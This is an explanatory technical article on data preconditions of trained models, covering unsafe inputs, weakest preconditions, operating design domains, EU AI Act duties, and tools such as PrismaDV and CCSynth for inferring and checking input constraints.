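# Data preconditions of trained models: finding what a model assumes about its inputs and detecting when the assumption fails

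## What it means for a model to assume something about its inputs

A data precondition is a condition that an input should meet before anyone relies on a trained model's output for it. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers attach such conditions to pieces of code. For example, a square-root routine requires a number that is not negative. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) applied the idea to neural networks in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*. They did so because developers train a network under assumptions about the data that may fail when people use it on new data.

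Training data are past examples. Each example has features, the measured quantities that go into the model, and usually a label, the answer the model should produce. For a model of flight delays, the features might be departure time, arrival time and duration, and the label might be the delay in minutes. A learning algorithm searches a model class for a function that reproduces the labels. A model class is a family of functions, such as all linear functions or all possible settings of one network's weights. In deployment, people use the chosen function on new inputs whose labels they do not yet have. If the new inputs come from a different population, season or sensor than the training examples, statisticians call the change distribution shift, and accuracy often falls.

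A model "assumes" a condition on its input if its output is dependable only while that condition holds. The word is shorthand, since a model holds no beliefs. Developers write down a few of these conditions, but many others arise during training without anyone choosing them.

### How an assumption gets in unnoticed

Suppose every training example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ happens to be twice x₁. The label is 3 when x₁ is 1, 6 when x₁ is 2, and so on. At least three linear functions fit these data without error.

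| Function | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3·x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 6 |
| 1.5·x₂ | 3 | 7.5 |

The input (1, 2) satisfies the doubling rule, x₂ = 2·x₁, and (1, 5) does not. More data that satisfies the rule would not help to choose between the three functions, since they all give identical outputs on such data. Held-out test examples would not help either if they came from the same source, as they usually do.

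Infinitely many functions fit the training data, because 3·x₁ + b·(x₂ − 2·x₁) fits for any number b. The three in the table have b equal to 0, 1 and 1.5. On the training data, x₂ − 2·x₁ is zero, so b has no effect. At (1, 5) that difference equals 3, so the output is 3 + 3b, which can be any number. The rule x₂ = 2·x₁ became a precondition without anyone programming it in, because every training example satisfied it and the algorithm still had to set b to some value.

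Real data contain many such coincidences. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a flight-delay model trained only on daytime flights, for which arrival time minus departure time is very nearly the flight's duration. Overnight flights break that relation, and the model did much worse on them.

### Unsafe inputs

Fariha and colleagues turn the example into a definition. Let C be the model class, D the training inputs and Y their labels. A new input t is "unsafe" if C contains two functions f and g that both fit all the training data (f(D) = g(D) = Y) but give different outputs for t (f(t) ≠ g(t)). The user cannot know which function the algorithm returned or which is right, so the prediction on t deserves caution.

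In the paper's worked example, the training inputs are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), the labels are 1, 2 and 3, and C is the class of linear functions. Every function that fits has the form α·A₁ + A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the two features and α is any number. The input (1, 4) is unsafe because α = 0 gives 4 and α = 1 gives 5. The input (0, 4) is safe because every α gives 4, even though its second feature is larger than any value in training. An unusual input can therefore be safe. In the doubling example, (100, 200) is safe for the same reason, however far it lies from the training examples.

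The paper then proposes that there is an ideal constraint on the inputs which every training example satisfies and which a new input violates if and only if it is unsafe. The constraint is that any two functions in C that both fit the training data give the same output on the input. The proof is that training examples satisfy the constraint because functions that fit the labels agree there, and an input that violates it is unsafe by definition. The proposition is therefore true, but it nearly restates the definition and gives no way to compute the constraint for a complicated class. In the small cases, the constraint does simplify to a usable condition, which is A₁ = 0 in the paper's example and x₂ = 2·x₁ in the doubling example.

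For harder cases, Fariha and colleagues use a one-sided check. Suppose an expression F is zero on every training example, and the class is flexible enough that F can be used to change a function that fits the training data into another function in the class, as b·(x₂ − 2·x₁) did above. Then any input on which F is not zero is unsafe. The check never flags a safe input, but it can miss unsafe ones. Their discovery algorithm looks for approximate equalities of this kind in noisy tables.

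A model may also be right on an unsafe input, as the paper acknowledges, because it may have learned the right function by luck. It is more troubling that a model can be wrong on a safe input. Suppose that the true label follows 3·x₁ only up to x₁ = 10 and stays flat afterwards. All the linear functions that fit then agree on (100, 200), which makes it safe, but they are all wrong. Agreement among the candidates is evidence of correctness only if the true relation is one of them.

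When the class C is as large as possible, containing every function from inputs to labels, the ideal constraint reduces to "this input is one of the training examples". For any input outside the training data, we can take a function f that fits the data and change its value at that one input. The altered function still fits and still belongs to C, but the two functions disagree at that input, so the input is unsafe. A monitor built on this constraint would therefore reject every new input.

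Deep networks come close to this extreme. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts, popular networks fitted the random labels nearly perfectly, but their error on test images stayed high because there was nothing to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a network's expressive power cannot by itself explain why networks do well on natural data. The experiment also raises a problem for the definition of unsafe inputs. If we add an unseen picture to the training set, labelled "cat" in one version and "truck" in another, a network able to fit random labels can presumably fit either version. The two resulting functions agree on the original training data but disagree about the picture.

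One solution is to assume that the true function belongs to a restricted class. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied a classifier that refuses to answer whenever the functions in the class that fit the training data disagree about the input. For linear classifiers, this is easy to test by adding the input to the training set with each of the two labels in turn. If a linear boundary can separate the classes both times, the classifier refuses. If the labels contain no noise and the true function belongs to the class, its answers are never wrong, and no other strategy with that guarantee answers more often. For a finite class of |F| functions and m training examples, the share of inputs it refuses shrinks in proportion to 1/m, with a factor that grows with |F|.

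Infinite classes are harder to handle, even simple ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for linear classifiers there is a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero error must refuse every input. If the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, they can guarantee that the learner answers a substantial share. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives the measure that determines whether refusals can grow slowly when nothing is known about the distribution, the "star number" of the class. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one base function and, for each input, a variant that differs from the base on that input and none of the others. The star number is 2 for rules that answer "yes" above some threshold on a line. It is infinite for linear classifiers in the plane, because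 a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from all the others. If the star number s is finite, refusals over T inputs need grow no faster than s·log T, but if it is infinite, growth this slow is impossible in the worst case.

The other solution is to keep the large class and consider which functions the training procedure favours. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep networks generalize through "soft inductive biases", meaning that the class is flexible but training favours the simpler functions among those that fit. An input would then be unsafe if the functions that training might plausibly return give different outputs for it. This definition is closer to practice, but it depends on the whole training procedure, for which nobody has a convenient formula.

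The doubling example also shows a flaw in the revised definition. Gradient descent, which corrects the weights in small repeated steps, arrives at 0.6·x₁ + 1.2·x₂ if it starts from zero weights. This is the fitting function with the smallest weights, and it gives 6.6 at (1, 5). Repeating the training always gives 6.6, so the revised definition counts (1, 5) as safe, even though the true value may be 3. A learning bias makes the trained models agree, but whether they are correct depends on whether the true function fits that bias.

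### Preconditions and postconditions

The terms for stating such conditions exactly come from the study of program correctness. A postcondition is a condition on the output, such as "the predicted class is c" or "the score is at least 0.95". A precondition is a condition on the input. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of a program S and a postcondition R, which holds for exactly those starting states from which S is guaranteed to finish with R true. "Weakest" means that it excludes as few starting states as possible. Tony Hoare had earlier used sufficient preconditions, and Dijkstra asked for conditions that are also necessary.

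His first derivation is of a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is that m equals one of them and is at least as large as both. To find when the single instruction "m := x" achieves this, we substitute x for m in the postcondition, which gives (x = x or x = y), x ≥ x, and x ≥ y. Only the last can fail, so the weakest precondition is x ≥ y. For two instructions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the second, whose weakest precondition becomes the postcondition of the first. A neural network is also a sequence of steps, its layers, so Ahmed and colleagues could try to carry a condition on the final output back to the input features.

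The exact condition is often too hard to compute, so people use an approximation. Suppose both features in the earlier model x₁ + x₂ are zero or more, and the postcondition is that the output is at most 10.

| Precondition | Condition on the input | Error when it serves as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 | None |
| Sufficient | x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 6 | False alarm: rejects (1, 8), whose output is 9 |
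| Necessary | x₁ ≤ 10 | Missed violation: accepts (9, 9), whose output is 18 |

A sufficient precondition guarantees the postcondition but may exclude acceptable inputs, while a necessary precondition holds for every acceptable input but may also hold for unacceptable ones. In *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) preferred necessary preconditions for tools that infer conditions automatically, partly because an early version of their code checker had inferred sufficient ones and professional programmers filed bug reports calling them wrong. On code without existing annotations, the later version found necessary preconditions for almost 64% of the methods that had warnings, and in 27% of those cases the conditions were also sufficient.

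One of their examples shows how much the weakest precondition and a necessary precondition can differ. A method steps through an array (a numbered list of values) and runs one position past the end unless a random choice stops it sooner. No array guarantees a run without error, so the weakest precondition is "false", which rules out every input. An empty array always fails at the first step, so "the array is not empty" is a necessary precondition. The two differ because a run on the same array can succeed one time and fail the next. A network with fixed weights and no random steps gives one output for each input, so for a given postcondition a single exact condition is both necessary and sufficient, and any gap between the preconditions we find comes from the difficulty of computing it. If a model draws its output at random, the two preconditions can differ again, as they do for the array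 method.

Conditions derived from training data alone provide neither guarantee. Fariha and colleagues concede that their constraints can flag inputs that the model gets right, because the model may not use the relation that a constraint describes. They also concede that linear constraints can miss a nonlinear relation.

### Operating conditions, training distribution and model scope

When people say that an input violates a model's assumptions, they may mean different conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three, which different research communities had developed largely in isolation.

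A system's operating conditions are the circumstances in which its designers say it is meant to work. Transport engineers call them the operational design domain, and the definition the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. For a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft, the conditions might include clear daylight and a roll angle within 10 degrees of level. People write these conditions as rules, and onboard instruments can often check them without running the model.

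The training distribution is the source of the training examples. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything that source would produce. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the data and stays the same whichever model the developers fit.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. In Dijkstra's terms, it is the weakest precondition for the postcondition "the output is correct". Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes. If the true relation in the doubling example is 3·x₁, then (1, 5) is in the scope of the model 3·x₁ but outside the scope of x₁ + x₂. Users want to know a model's scope, but nobody can compute it in deployment because that would require the true answers.

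Inputs can fall inside one of these sets and outside another. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset met the operating conditions the team had declared, and they removed the other 4,344 before training their detector. The paper's diagram nevertheless places the training distribution inside the operating conditions, because developers are supposed to collect data that represent the conditions they declared. The diagram also confines the model scope to the operating conditions, on the grounds that nobody should give the model inputs from outside them, even inputs it would get right.

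Guérin and colleagues give cases of the other mismatches, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. As they brightened the test images in steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The network still recognized one cat at the strongest setting, even though the image was unlike the training data, so it was within the model's scope. It misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog that came from the same source as the training images. The term "out-of-distribution" is also vague. The images at the first step look different from the originals, but the network classifies four in five correctly, and no fact about the data settles whether they are out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues add that with high-dimensional inputs such as images, even ordinary test examples almost never lie geometrically between training examples, so only the training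 data are indisputably in-distribution. The earlier definition of unsafe inputs likewise left only the training data as safe once the model class was large enough.

An input's resemblance to the training data is a proxy for whether the model will handle it correctly. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs and found that it still missed some of the model's errors, because models also fail on inputs that resemble their training data. They propose judging monitors by the errors they catch.

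The meaning of "model scope" has begun to vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its final stage relies. A monitor can look for these features while the system is running, but it can't check whether the answer is correct. The answer can still be wrong when all the features are present, so an input can be in scope under this definition but out of scope under the one Guérin and colleagues gave.

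## Recording the assumptions already present in documents, schemas and code

Some preconditions are written down before anyone analyses the model. Engineers state them in specifications, data teams encode them as rules on tables, and programmers build them into the code that prepares the inputs. These are the easiest assumptions to recover because the work is mostly reading, but they don't include everything the model assumes. The rule x₂ = 2·x₁ in the earlier example came from the training data and would not appear in any document or code.

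### Turning operating conditions into measurable limits

The practice of declaring operating conditions comes from automated driving. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces it to SAE J3016, a standard that defines levels of driving automation. Unlike the aviation definition given earlier, the SAE definition also covers road and traffic features that must be present or absent. A later driving standard, ISO 34503, separates the declared conditions from the "target operational domain", which is everything the vehicle may meet on real roads. Nobody can specify all of that, so designers must ensure that the system runs only under the declared conditions and switches off outside them.

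Developers of driving systems usually describe these conditions through scenarios. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) proposes starting from the data instead, by listing the parameters that define the conditions and the categories of data that the system can encounter. Cappi and colleagues worked through such a case, the runway-detection task mentioned earlier, starting with six measurements of the aircraft's position and orientation.

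| Measurement | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the ground | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The engineers then added three restrictions. The runway must have the standard stripes near its threshold, nothing may hide any part of it, and the aircraft may be on the approach to only one runway at a time. They added the last restriction because the model, an object detector, cannot choose between two parallel runways. The designers of the whole landing system must then accept this restriction or change their design.

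The detector receives only an image, so the engineers also have to translate miles and degrees into properties of images. Until they do, the condition on the input is "any image that a camera could take during a landing", which no program can check. Part of the translation is geometry, since the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length determine where the runway can appear in the picture. Weather is harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest replacing it with ranges of brightness and contrast, and a distribution over each range. The distribution may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. They ask for a rationale for each replacement. Brightness is only a proxy for weather, since dusk can darken an image as much as cloud does.

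Dario and colleagues built a monitor from these conditions, but it checked only the six measurements in the table. The written conditions also included clear daylight and no fog or rain, which the monitor could not check because the dataset had no record of weather or lighting. When the team later added artificial fog, blur and noise to test images, the monitor could not detect the change because the aircraft's position and angles stayed the same. Their count of training images that met the declared conditions also covered only the geometry. A useful record therefore lists, beside each condition, the instrument or image property that would reveal a violation.

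### What regulators ask developers to state

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define operating conditions for the machine-learning part of a system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) states that these conditions must also guide how developers select, collect and prepare the data. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), EASA's guidelines specify certain properties of the conditions but no format or method for writing them down.

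The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data. Under paragraph 2(d), this includes "the formulation of assumptions", especially about what the data should measure and represent. The developers of a hiring model, for example, might have to state that they treat supervisors' ratings as a measure of job performance. Under paragraph 4, the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

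Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires the instructions for use to declare a system's limits, including its expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give specifications for the input data, which is the closest the two articles come to requiring a written data precondition. The information must be understandable to people and can be provided "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise", so a paragraph in a manual could satisfy the article even if no program can check the condition. The duty doesn't cover an assumption that arose by accident in training and that nobody knows about, unless someone could have foreseen its effects.

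These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

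The Act affects aviation indirectly. Under the same amending regulation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Articles 10 and 13, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to those requirements. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

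### Rules inferred from a sample of data

For data in tables, software can draft part of the record. Engineers use data unit tests, which are lists of conditions that a program checks on each new batch before passing it on. A typical condition is that column A has a value in at least 99% of the rows where column B exceeds ten. Widely used tools for these tests include TensorFlow Data Validation, Amazon's Deequ and Great Expectations.

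*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes how TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ generate constraints automatically. Each tool profiles a sample by computing statistics for each column, then uses rules of thumb to turn the statistics into constraints. Great Expectations relied on people to write constraints by hand, although its cloud service had announced an AI feature that suggests them.

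Suppose an engineer profiles a month of flight records this way. Each rule in the table below follows from the sample, and each can be wrong in two directions.

| Pattern in the sample | Rule | Possible false alarm | Possible missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durations are whole numbers | The type is integer | A new export writes 95 as 95.0 | Durations arrive in seconds, also as whole numbers |
| Durations run from 35 to 410 minutes | The value lies between 35 and 410 | A genuine flight of 430 minutes | A typing error turns 95 into 59 |
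| Every flight has a gate | No gate is missing | A cancelled flight has no gate | Someone fills the gaps with "unknown" |
| The carriers are A, B and C | The carrier is A, B or C | Carrier D starts flying | A fault labels A's flights as B's |

Rules copied closely from a sample are too strict because a sample rarely contains every valid value. If a valid category occurs in one row in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 rows will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The problem is worse for ranges. If a sample and a new batch of equal size are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the largest value overall is equally likely to be in either, and so is the smallest. The chance that the sample contains both is about one in four, so about three batches in four will contain a value outside the sample's range even though the distribution hasn't changed.

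An engineer can widen the range or tolerate a small share of unknown categories, but the looser rule will miss more real errors. The engineer cannot tell from the sample how loose to make the rule, because that depends on what the program or model does with an unusual value. Chen and colleagues report that engineers usually have to edit the suggested constraints by hand. In the terms defined earlier, such a rule is neither a sufficient nor a necessary precondition of any particular program or model.

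### Preprocessing that differs between training and serving

A batch can pass every rule on the raw table and still reach the model in the wrong form, because preprocessing code converts units, fills gaps and rescales numbers in between. Developers often write this code once for training and again for serving, when the deployed model answers requests. If the two versions rescale numbers differently, the model receives inputs on a different scale from its training data and usually returns an answer without an error message.

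Suppose the training code standardizes flight durations with the formula z = (x − 120)/40, where 120 minutes is the training mean and 40 minutes the standard deviation. A flight of 160 minutes becomes 1 and a flight of 80 minutes becomes −1. If the serving code applies the same formula to durations in hours, those two flights become about −2.93 and −2.97. The model then receives nearly identical inputs for the two flights, both equivalent to durations under three minutes. A rule that durations must be positive would miss this mistake, but a rule that they must exceed 30 would catch it, provided the rule runs on the values the serving code uses.

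Scaling can go wrong even when the units agree. If the serving code recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every batch, a 160-minute flight becomes 1 in a batch whose statistics match the training data but 0 in a batch that averages 160 minutes. The model's input then depends on which other flights are in the batch. A monitor placed after the rescaling step also cannot detect changes in the mean or spread of the durations, because every rescaled batch has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. To find differences between the training and serving code, developers can run the same raw records through both and compare the results value by value. Storing the training statistics with the model and using the same code for training and serving removes the most common causes.

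With sensor data, the mismatch can come from the equipment. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. New recordings may differ from the training data in where the electrodes sit, how many readings the recorder takes per second, or how the signal was filtered. The model accepts any array of the right size. If it learned from 256 readings per second and receives 512, a rhythm of three cycles per second looks like one of 1.5, because the model's one-second window now holds only half a second of recording.

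### Contracts that a program can check

Developers sometimes write such conditions in a model card or a datasheet, standard documents that describe a model or a dataset. Wong and colleagues object that a person has to read and interpret these documents, since they contain no rules that a program can check. They proposed MLGuard, which uses a machine-readable contract. A developer writes the preconditions and postconditions in a structured text file, along with the action to take if one fails. A generator then turns the file into a wrapper around the model.

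The sample contract for the seizure model has two preconditions. The input must match a schema for a standard electrode layout at 256 readings per second, and a violation stops the program. The input must also follow the same distribution as the training data. Because this cannot be checked with certainty, the contract names an out-of-distribution detector and a confidence threshold of 0.95, above which the wrapper logs a warning. The postcondition is that the output probabilities sum to one. Unlike a plain list of rules on columns, the contract treats definite faults differently from statistically suspected ones.

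Wong and colleagues published MLGuard as a design, in a four-page paper with no working tool or measurements. They planned to develop a specification language, build a prototype and then run case studies in industry. The paper gives no evidence that such contracts prevent errors or that developers would keep them up to date. The main difficulty also remains, because someone has to know the preconditions before writing them in the file.

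### Inferring assumptions from code with PrismaDV

PrismaDV reduces that effort by using large language models to analyze the code that consumes the data. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional travel company whose booking table has columns for name, email, location, guest category, revenue and status. Each night a pipeline sends a new batch to three programs. One emails discounts to customers, one reports on active bookings, and one trains a model to predict whether a booking will be completed. The engineers protect all three with a single test that Deequ generated from a sample.

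On the first night the test passes, but the email program crashes because its code assumes that every booking with the status "COMPLETED" has an email address, and one does not. The next night the test rejects the batch because it contains the location "GER" and the guest category 3, both of which are valid and harmless. The engineers override the alarm, and the model-training program then crashes because it divides revenue by the column's standard deviation, which is zero in this batch. A rule about single rows could not have caught this, because each revenue value was acceptable on its own.

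Chen and colleagues therefore want each program to have its own test, which should accept a batch exactly when the program finishes and behaves as intended on that batch. This condition is the program's weakest precondition, with the whole batch as the input. PrismaDV approximates it in four steps.

1. It profiles a data sample on which the program is known to work, recording types, missing values, the number of distinct values and averages. A language model then reads the program and lists the columns it uses, alone or together. A column that the program never touches gets no rule.
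2. For each of those columns, the language model marks the lines of code that operate on it or on values derived from it. From the marked code it writes the assumptions in plain language, such as "completed bookings have an email address". PrismaDV stores each assumption with its columns and lines in a graph, so that an engineer can trace a rule back to its reason.
3. The language model turns each assumption into an executable constraint for Deequ or Great Expectations. In the booking example, these would require email to be complete wherever the status is "COMPLETED", and the standard deviation of revenue to be above zero.
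4. PrismaDV discards constraints that do not run, along with any that fail on the original sample.

Engineers can correct an inferred assumption by editing the sentence that states it, and the system then regenerates the constraint. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives the example of an inferred rule that the status must be "CLEARED", "IN PROGRESS" or "CANCELLED", although "PENDING" is also valid. Rules inferred from code can evidently be too strict in the same way as rules inferred from samples.

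#### How well it detects harmful batches

Chen and colleagues built two benchmarks. One, ICDBench, has 63 cases, some designed by hand and many taken from public code. Each contains a data sample, a piece of code with a hidden assumption, one new dataset that satisfies the assumption and one that violates it. PrismaDV with OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 61 of the 63 good datasets and rejected 48 of the 63 bad ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.8%. The best baseline, a single prompt to GPT-5 with two worked examples, scored 66.7%, and Deequ scored 61.5%.

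EIDBench tests tools on complete programs. It has 60 tasks on five datasets, with 25 corrupted batches per dataset, which gives 1,500 decisions. A batch counts as bad for a task if it crashes the program or violates one of the checks that were removed from the code before the tools received it. Of the 1,500 decisions, 673 involve bad batches and 827 involve safe ones.

The paper describes its published F1 scores as scores for detecting erroneous batches, but its counts reproduce them only if safe batches are the positive class. With that choice, a test that never flags anything scores 66.7% on ICDBench, the same as the best baseline, and about 71% on EIDBench, above every baseline. The last column of the table recomputes F1 from the EIDBench counts with erroneous batches as the positive class.

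| Method on EIDBench | Bad batches caught | Safe batches flagged | Published F1 | F1 for bad batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 83% | 84% | 24.2% | 58.2% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 68% | 57% | 50.3% | 56.9% |
| Prompt with examples, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 74% | 51.3% | 61.5% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 92% | 78% | 47.2% | 64.0% |
| PrismaDV, GPT-5 | 55% | 14% | 77.4% | 63.8% |
| PrismaDV, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 33% | 72.9% | 71.9% |

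Deequ flagged safe and bad batches at almost the same rate, so its alarms were practically useless for predicting whether a task would fail. PrismaDV separates them much better than any baseline. But the version with the highest published score missed 305 of the 673 bad batches, and it does no better than SWE-agent, a general programming agent, on the recomputed measure. The version using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash catches many more bad batches but also raises more false alarms, and it keeps a lead of about eight points. On ICDBench, the same recomputation reduces PrismaDV's lead from 21 points to about seven.

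The design of EIDBench also affects the comparison. Every batch is a corrupted copy of the original sample, and a "safe" batch is one whose corruption does not matter to the task. Deequ's false alarms on these batches are mostly reactions to real but irrelevant damage. The benchmark has no ordinary new batches with unfamiliar but valid values, which usually cause the false alarms in the booking example. A language model wrote the tasks and their hidden checks, and people reviewed them, so the assumptions may be tidier than those in old industrial code.

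Part of PrismaDV's lead may come from its last and simplest step, which discards constraints that do not hold on the data. According to Chen and colleagues, the prompting baselines often found the right constraint on ICDBench but added others that failed this test, and the paper describes no similar filter for them. On EIDBench, a constraint that fails on the original sample will probably also fail on most of the lightly corrupted copies, whether or not they are safe. Removing other parts of PrismaDV lowered F1 only slightly, by 0.9 points without the rules on several columns, 0.5 without the tracing of code lines and 0.2 without the written assumptions. The team did not report results without the filter.

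#### Learning from task failures

Once a test is in use, engineers learn which batches broke the program. PrismaDV uses this record to improve its prompts with a procedure called SIFTA. For each constraint, SIFTA computes the "failure precision", which is the share of rejected batches on which the task also failed. If a constraint rejects ten batches and the task fails on four of them, its failure precision is 0.4. The calculation leaves out batches that the constraint accepts, because a failure on one of them may have come from a different column.

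SIFTA takes the constraints with the lowest failure precision, traces them back to the assumptions and lines of code behind them, and gives all this to a language model, which proposes new prompts. It keeps a proposal only if the score on a separate sample improves. The tuned prompts averaged an F1 of 72.8% on new batches, compared with 67.7% for prompts the team wrote by hand. For new tasks on new batches, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 67.8%. Results varied widely between datasets. On new batches, the score rose from 70.1% to 86.9% for a dataset about students but fell from 68.6% to 64.3% for one about cricket.

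Failure precision penalizes false alarms but does not count the bad batches that a constraint lets through, so SIFTA does little to reduce these misses, which are the most common error PrismaDV makes with GPT-5. SIFTA also needs batches on which the task has already failed, and a new system has none. Chen and colleagues suggest creating them by injecting errors automatically. The prototype handles only single-file programs that read a single table, whereas many production pipelines join several tables across several scripts.

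## Finding constraints in the training data

PrismaDV can find an assumption only if some code depends on it. To look for an assumption that came from the training data instead, like the doubling rule, one can search the training table for combinations of features that barely change from row to row. Fariha and colleagues wrote CCSynth to do this search and named the resulting rules conformance constraints. Chemists were already using a closely related calculation to decide which molecules a model could handle.

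### Bounds on combinations of features

A conformance constraint has the form lb ≤ F(x) ≤ ub, where lb and ub are lower and upper bounds. The function F, called a projection, is a weighted sum of the numerical features, with fixed weights. A range on a single column, such as a flight duration between 35 and 410 minutes, is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. For daytime flights, a more useful projection is arrival time minus departure time minus duration, which stays within a few minutes of zero.

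CCSynth sets the bounds for F at its mean over the training rows, plus or minus four standard deviations (σ). The smallest and largest training values would make poor bounds, since one odd row can move them a long way. If F follows a bell curve, about 99.99% of values fall within four standard deviations of the mean. Whatever the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most one training row in 16 falls outside the bounds.

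Fariha and colleagues use a table of three rows, (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2), to show the benefit of combining features. The bounds below differ slightly from the published ones because they round σ before computing the bounds.

| Projection | Mean | σ | Bounds | Value at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.82 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0, inside |
| Y | 2 | 0.88 | −1.5 to 5.5 | 4, inside |
| X − Y | 0 | 0.22 | −0.9 to 0.9 | −4, outside |
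| X + Y | 4 | 1.69 | −2.7 to 10.7 | 4, inside |

The point (0, 4) passes both single-column checks, because 0 is an ordinary value for X and 4 is ordinary for Y. But X and Y never differ by more than 0.3 in the training rows. Here they differ by 4, so the bound on X − Y excludes the point.

CCSynth also measures how badly a row breaks a constraint. The violation score is 1 − exp(−excess/σ), where the excess is how far F(x) lies beyond the nearer bound. A row inside the bounds scores 0, a row one σ beyond them scores 0.63, and a row three σ beyond scores 0.95. At (0, 4), X − Y is about 14.5σ past its bound, so the score is nearly 1. If F is constant in the training data, σ is zero, so CCSynth multiplies the excess by a large number instead of dividing it by σ, and even a small departure scores nearly 1.

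### Why low-variance components give the strongest constraints

CCSynth chooses among the infinitely many possible projections with principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of a table so that the new axes, the components, are uncorrelated and can be ranked by variance. The components with the lowest variance are the most valuable for finding constraints. Their σ is small, so the bounds are close together, and a shift of a given size takes a row many standard deviations from the mean. Analysts usually discard these components and keep the few with the highest variance, which preserve most of the differences between rows.

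Fariha and colleagues prove a result that explains how correlated features lead to such components. Suppose two projections F₁ and F₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ of at least ½. The combination β₁F₁ + β₂F₂, with coefficients chosen so that β₁σ₁ = −β₂σ₂ and β₁² + β₂² = 1, has variance 2(1 − ρ)·β₁²σ₁². Since 2(1 − ρ) is at most 1 and β₁² is less than 1, this variance is smaller than σ₁² and, by symmetry, smaller than σ₂². For negative correlations, the argument is the same with one sign reversed.

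In the three-row table, ρ is 0.97, and the combination has a σ of 0.145, compared with 0.82 for X and 0.88 for Y. The new constraint is also stricter than either old one on any row that goes against the correlation, such as (0, 4), which has a low X and a high Y. Principal component analysis gives, in a single calculation, the end result of repeatedly combining correlated projections in this way. Its components have no correlation left to use, and no projection of the same length varies less than the last component.

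Independent work on detecting change supports the same choice. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, proved that for two variables the least-varying component is the most sensitive to a change in the distribution. This is almost always the case when only one parameter of a bell-shaped distribution changes. His simulations gave similar results with more variables. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) reproduced the pattern for stationary systems, whose normal behaviour does not vary over time.

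### The algorithm and its cost

CCSynth computes its constraints in four steps.

1. It drops the columns that are not numerical and adds a column of ones, which lets the calculation absorb constants.
2. It multiplies the transposed table by the table itself, which gives a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions of the components.
3. It removes the coefficient for the column of ones from each eigenvector and rescales the rest to length one. Each result is a projection.
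4. It runs every projection over the training rows to find the mean and σ, sets the bounds, and gives the constraint a weight proportional to 1/log(2 + σ). The weights add up to one.

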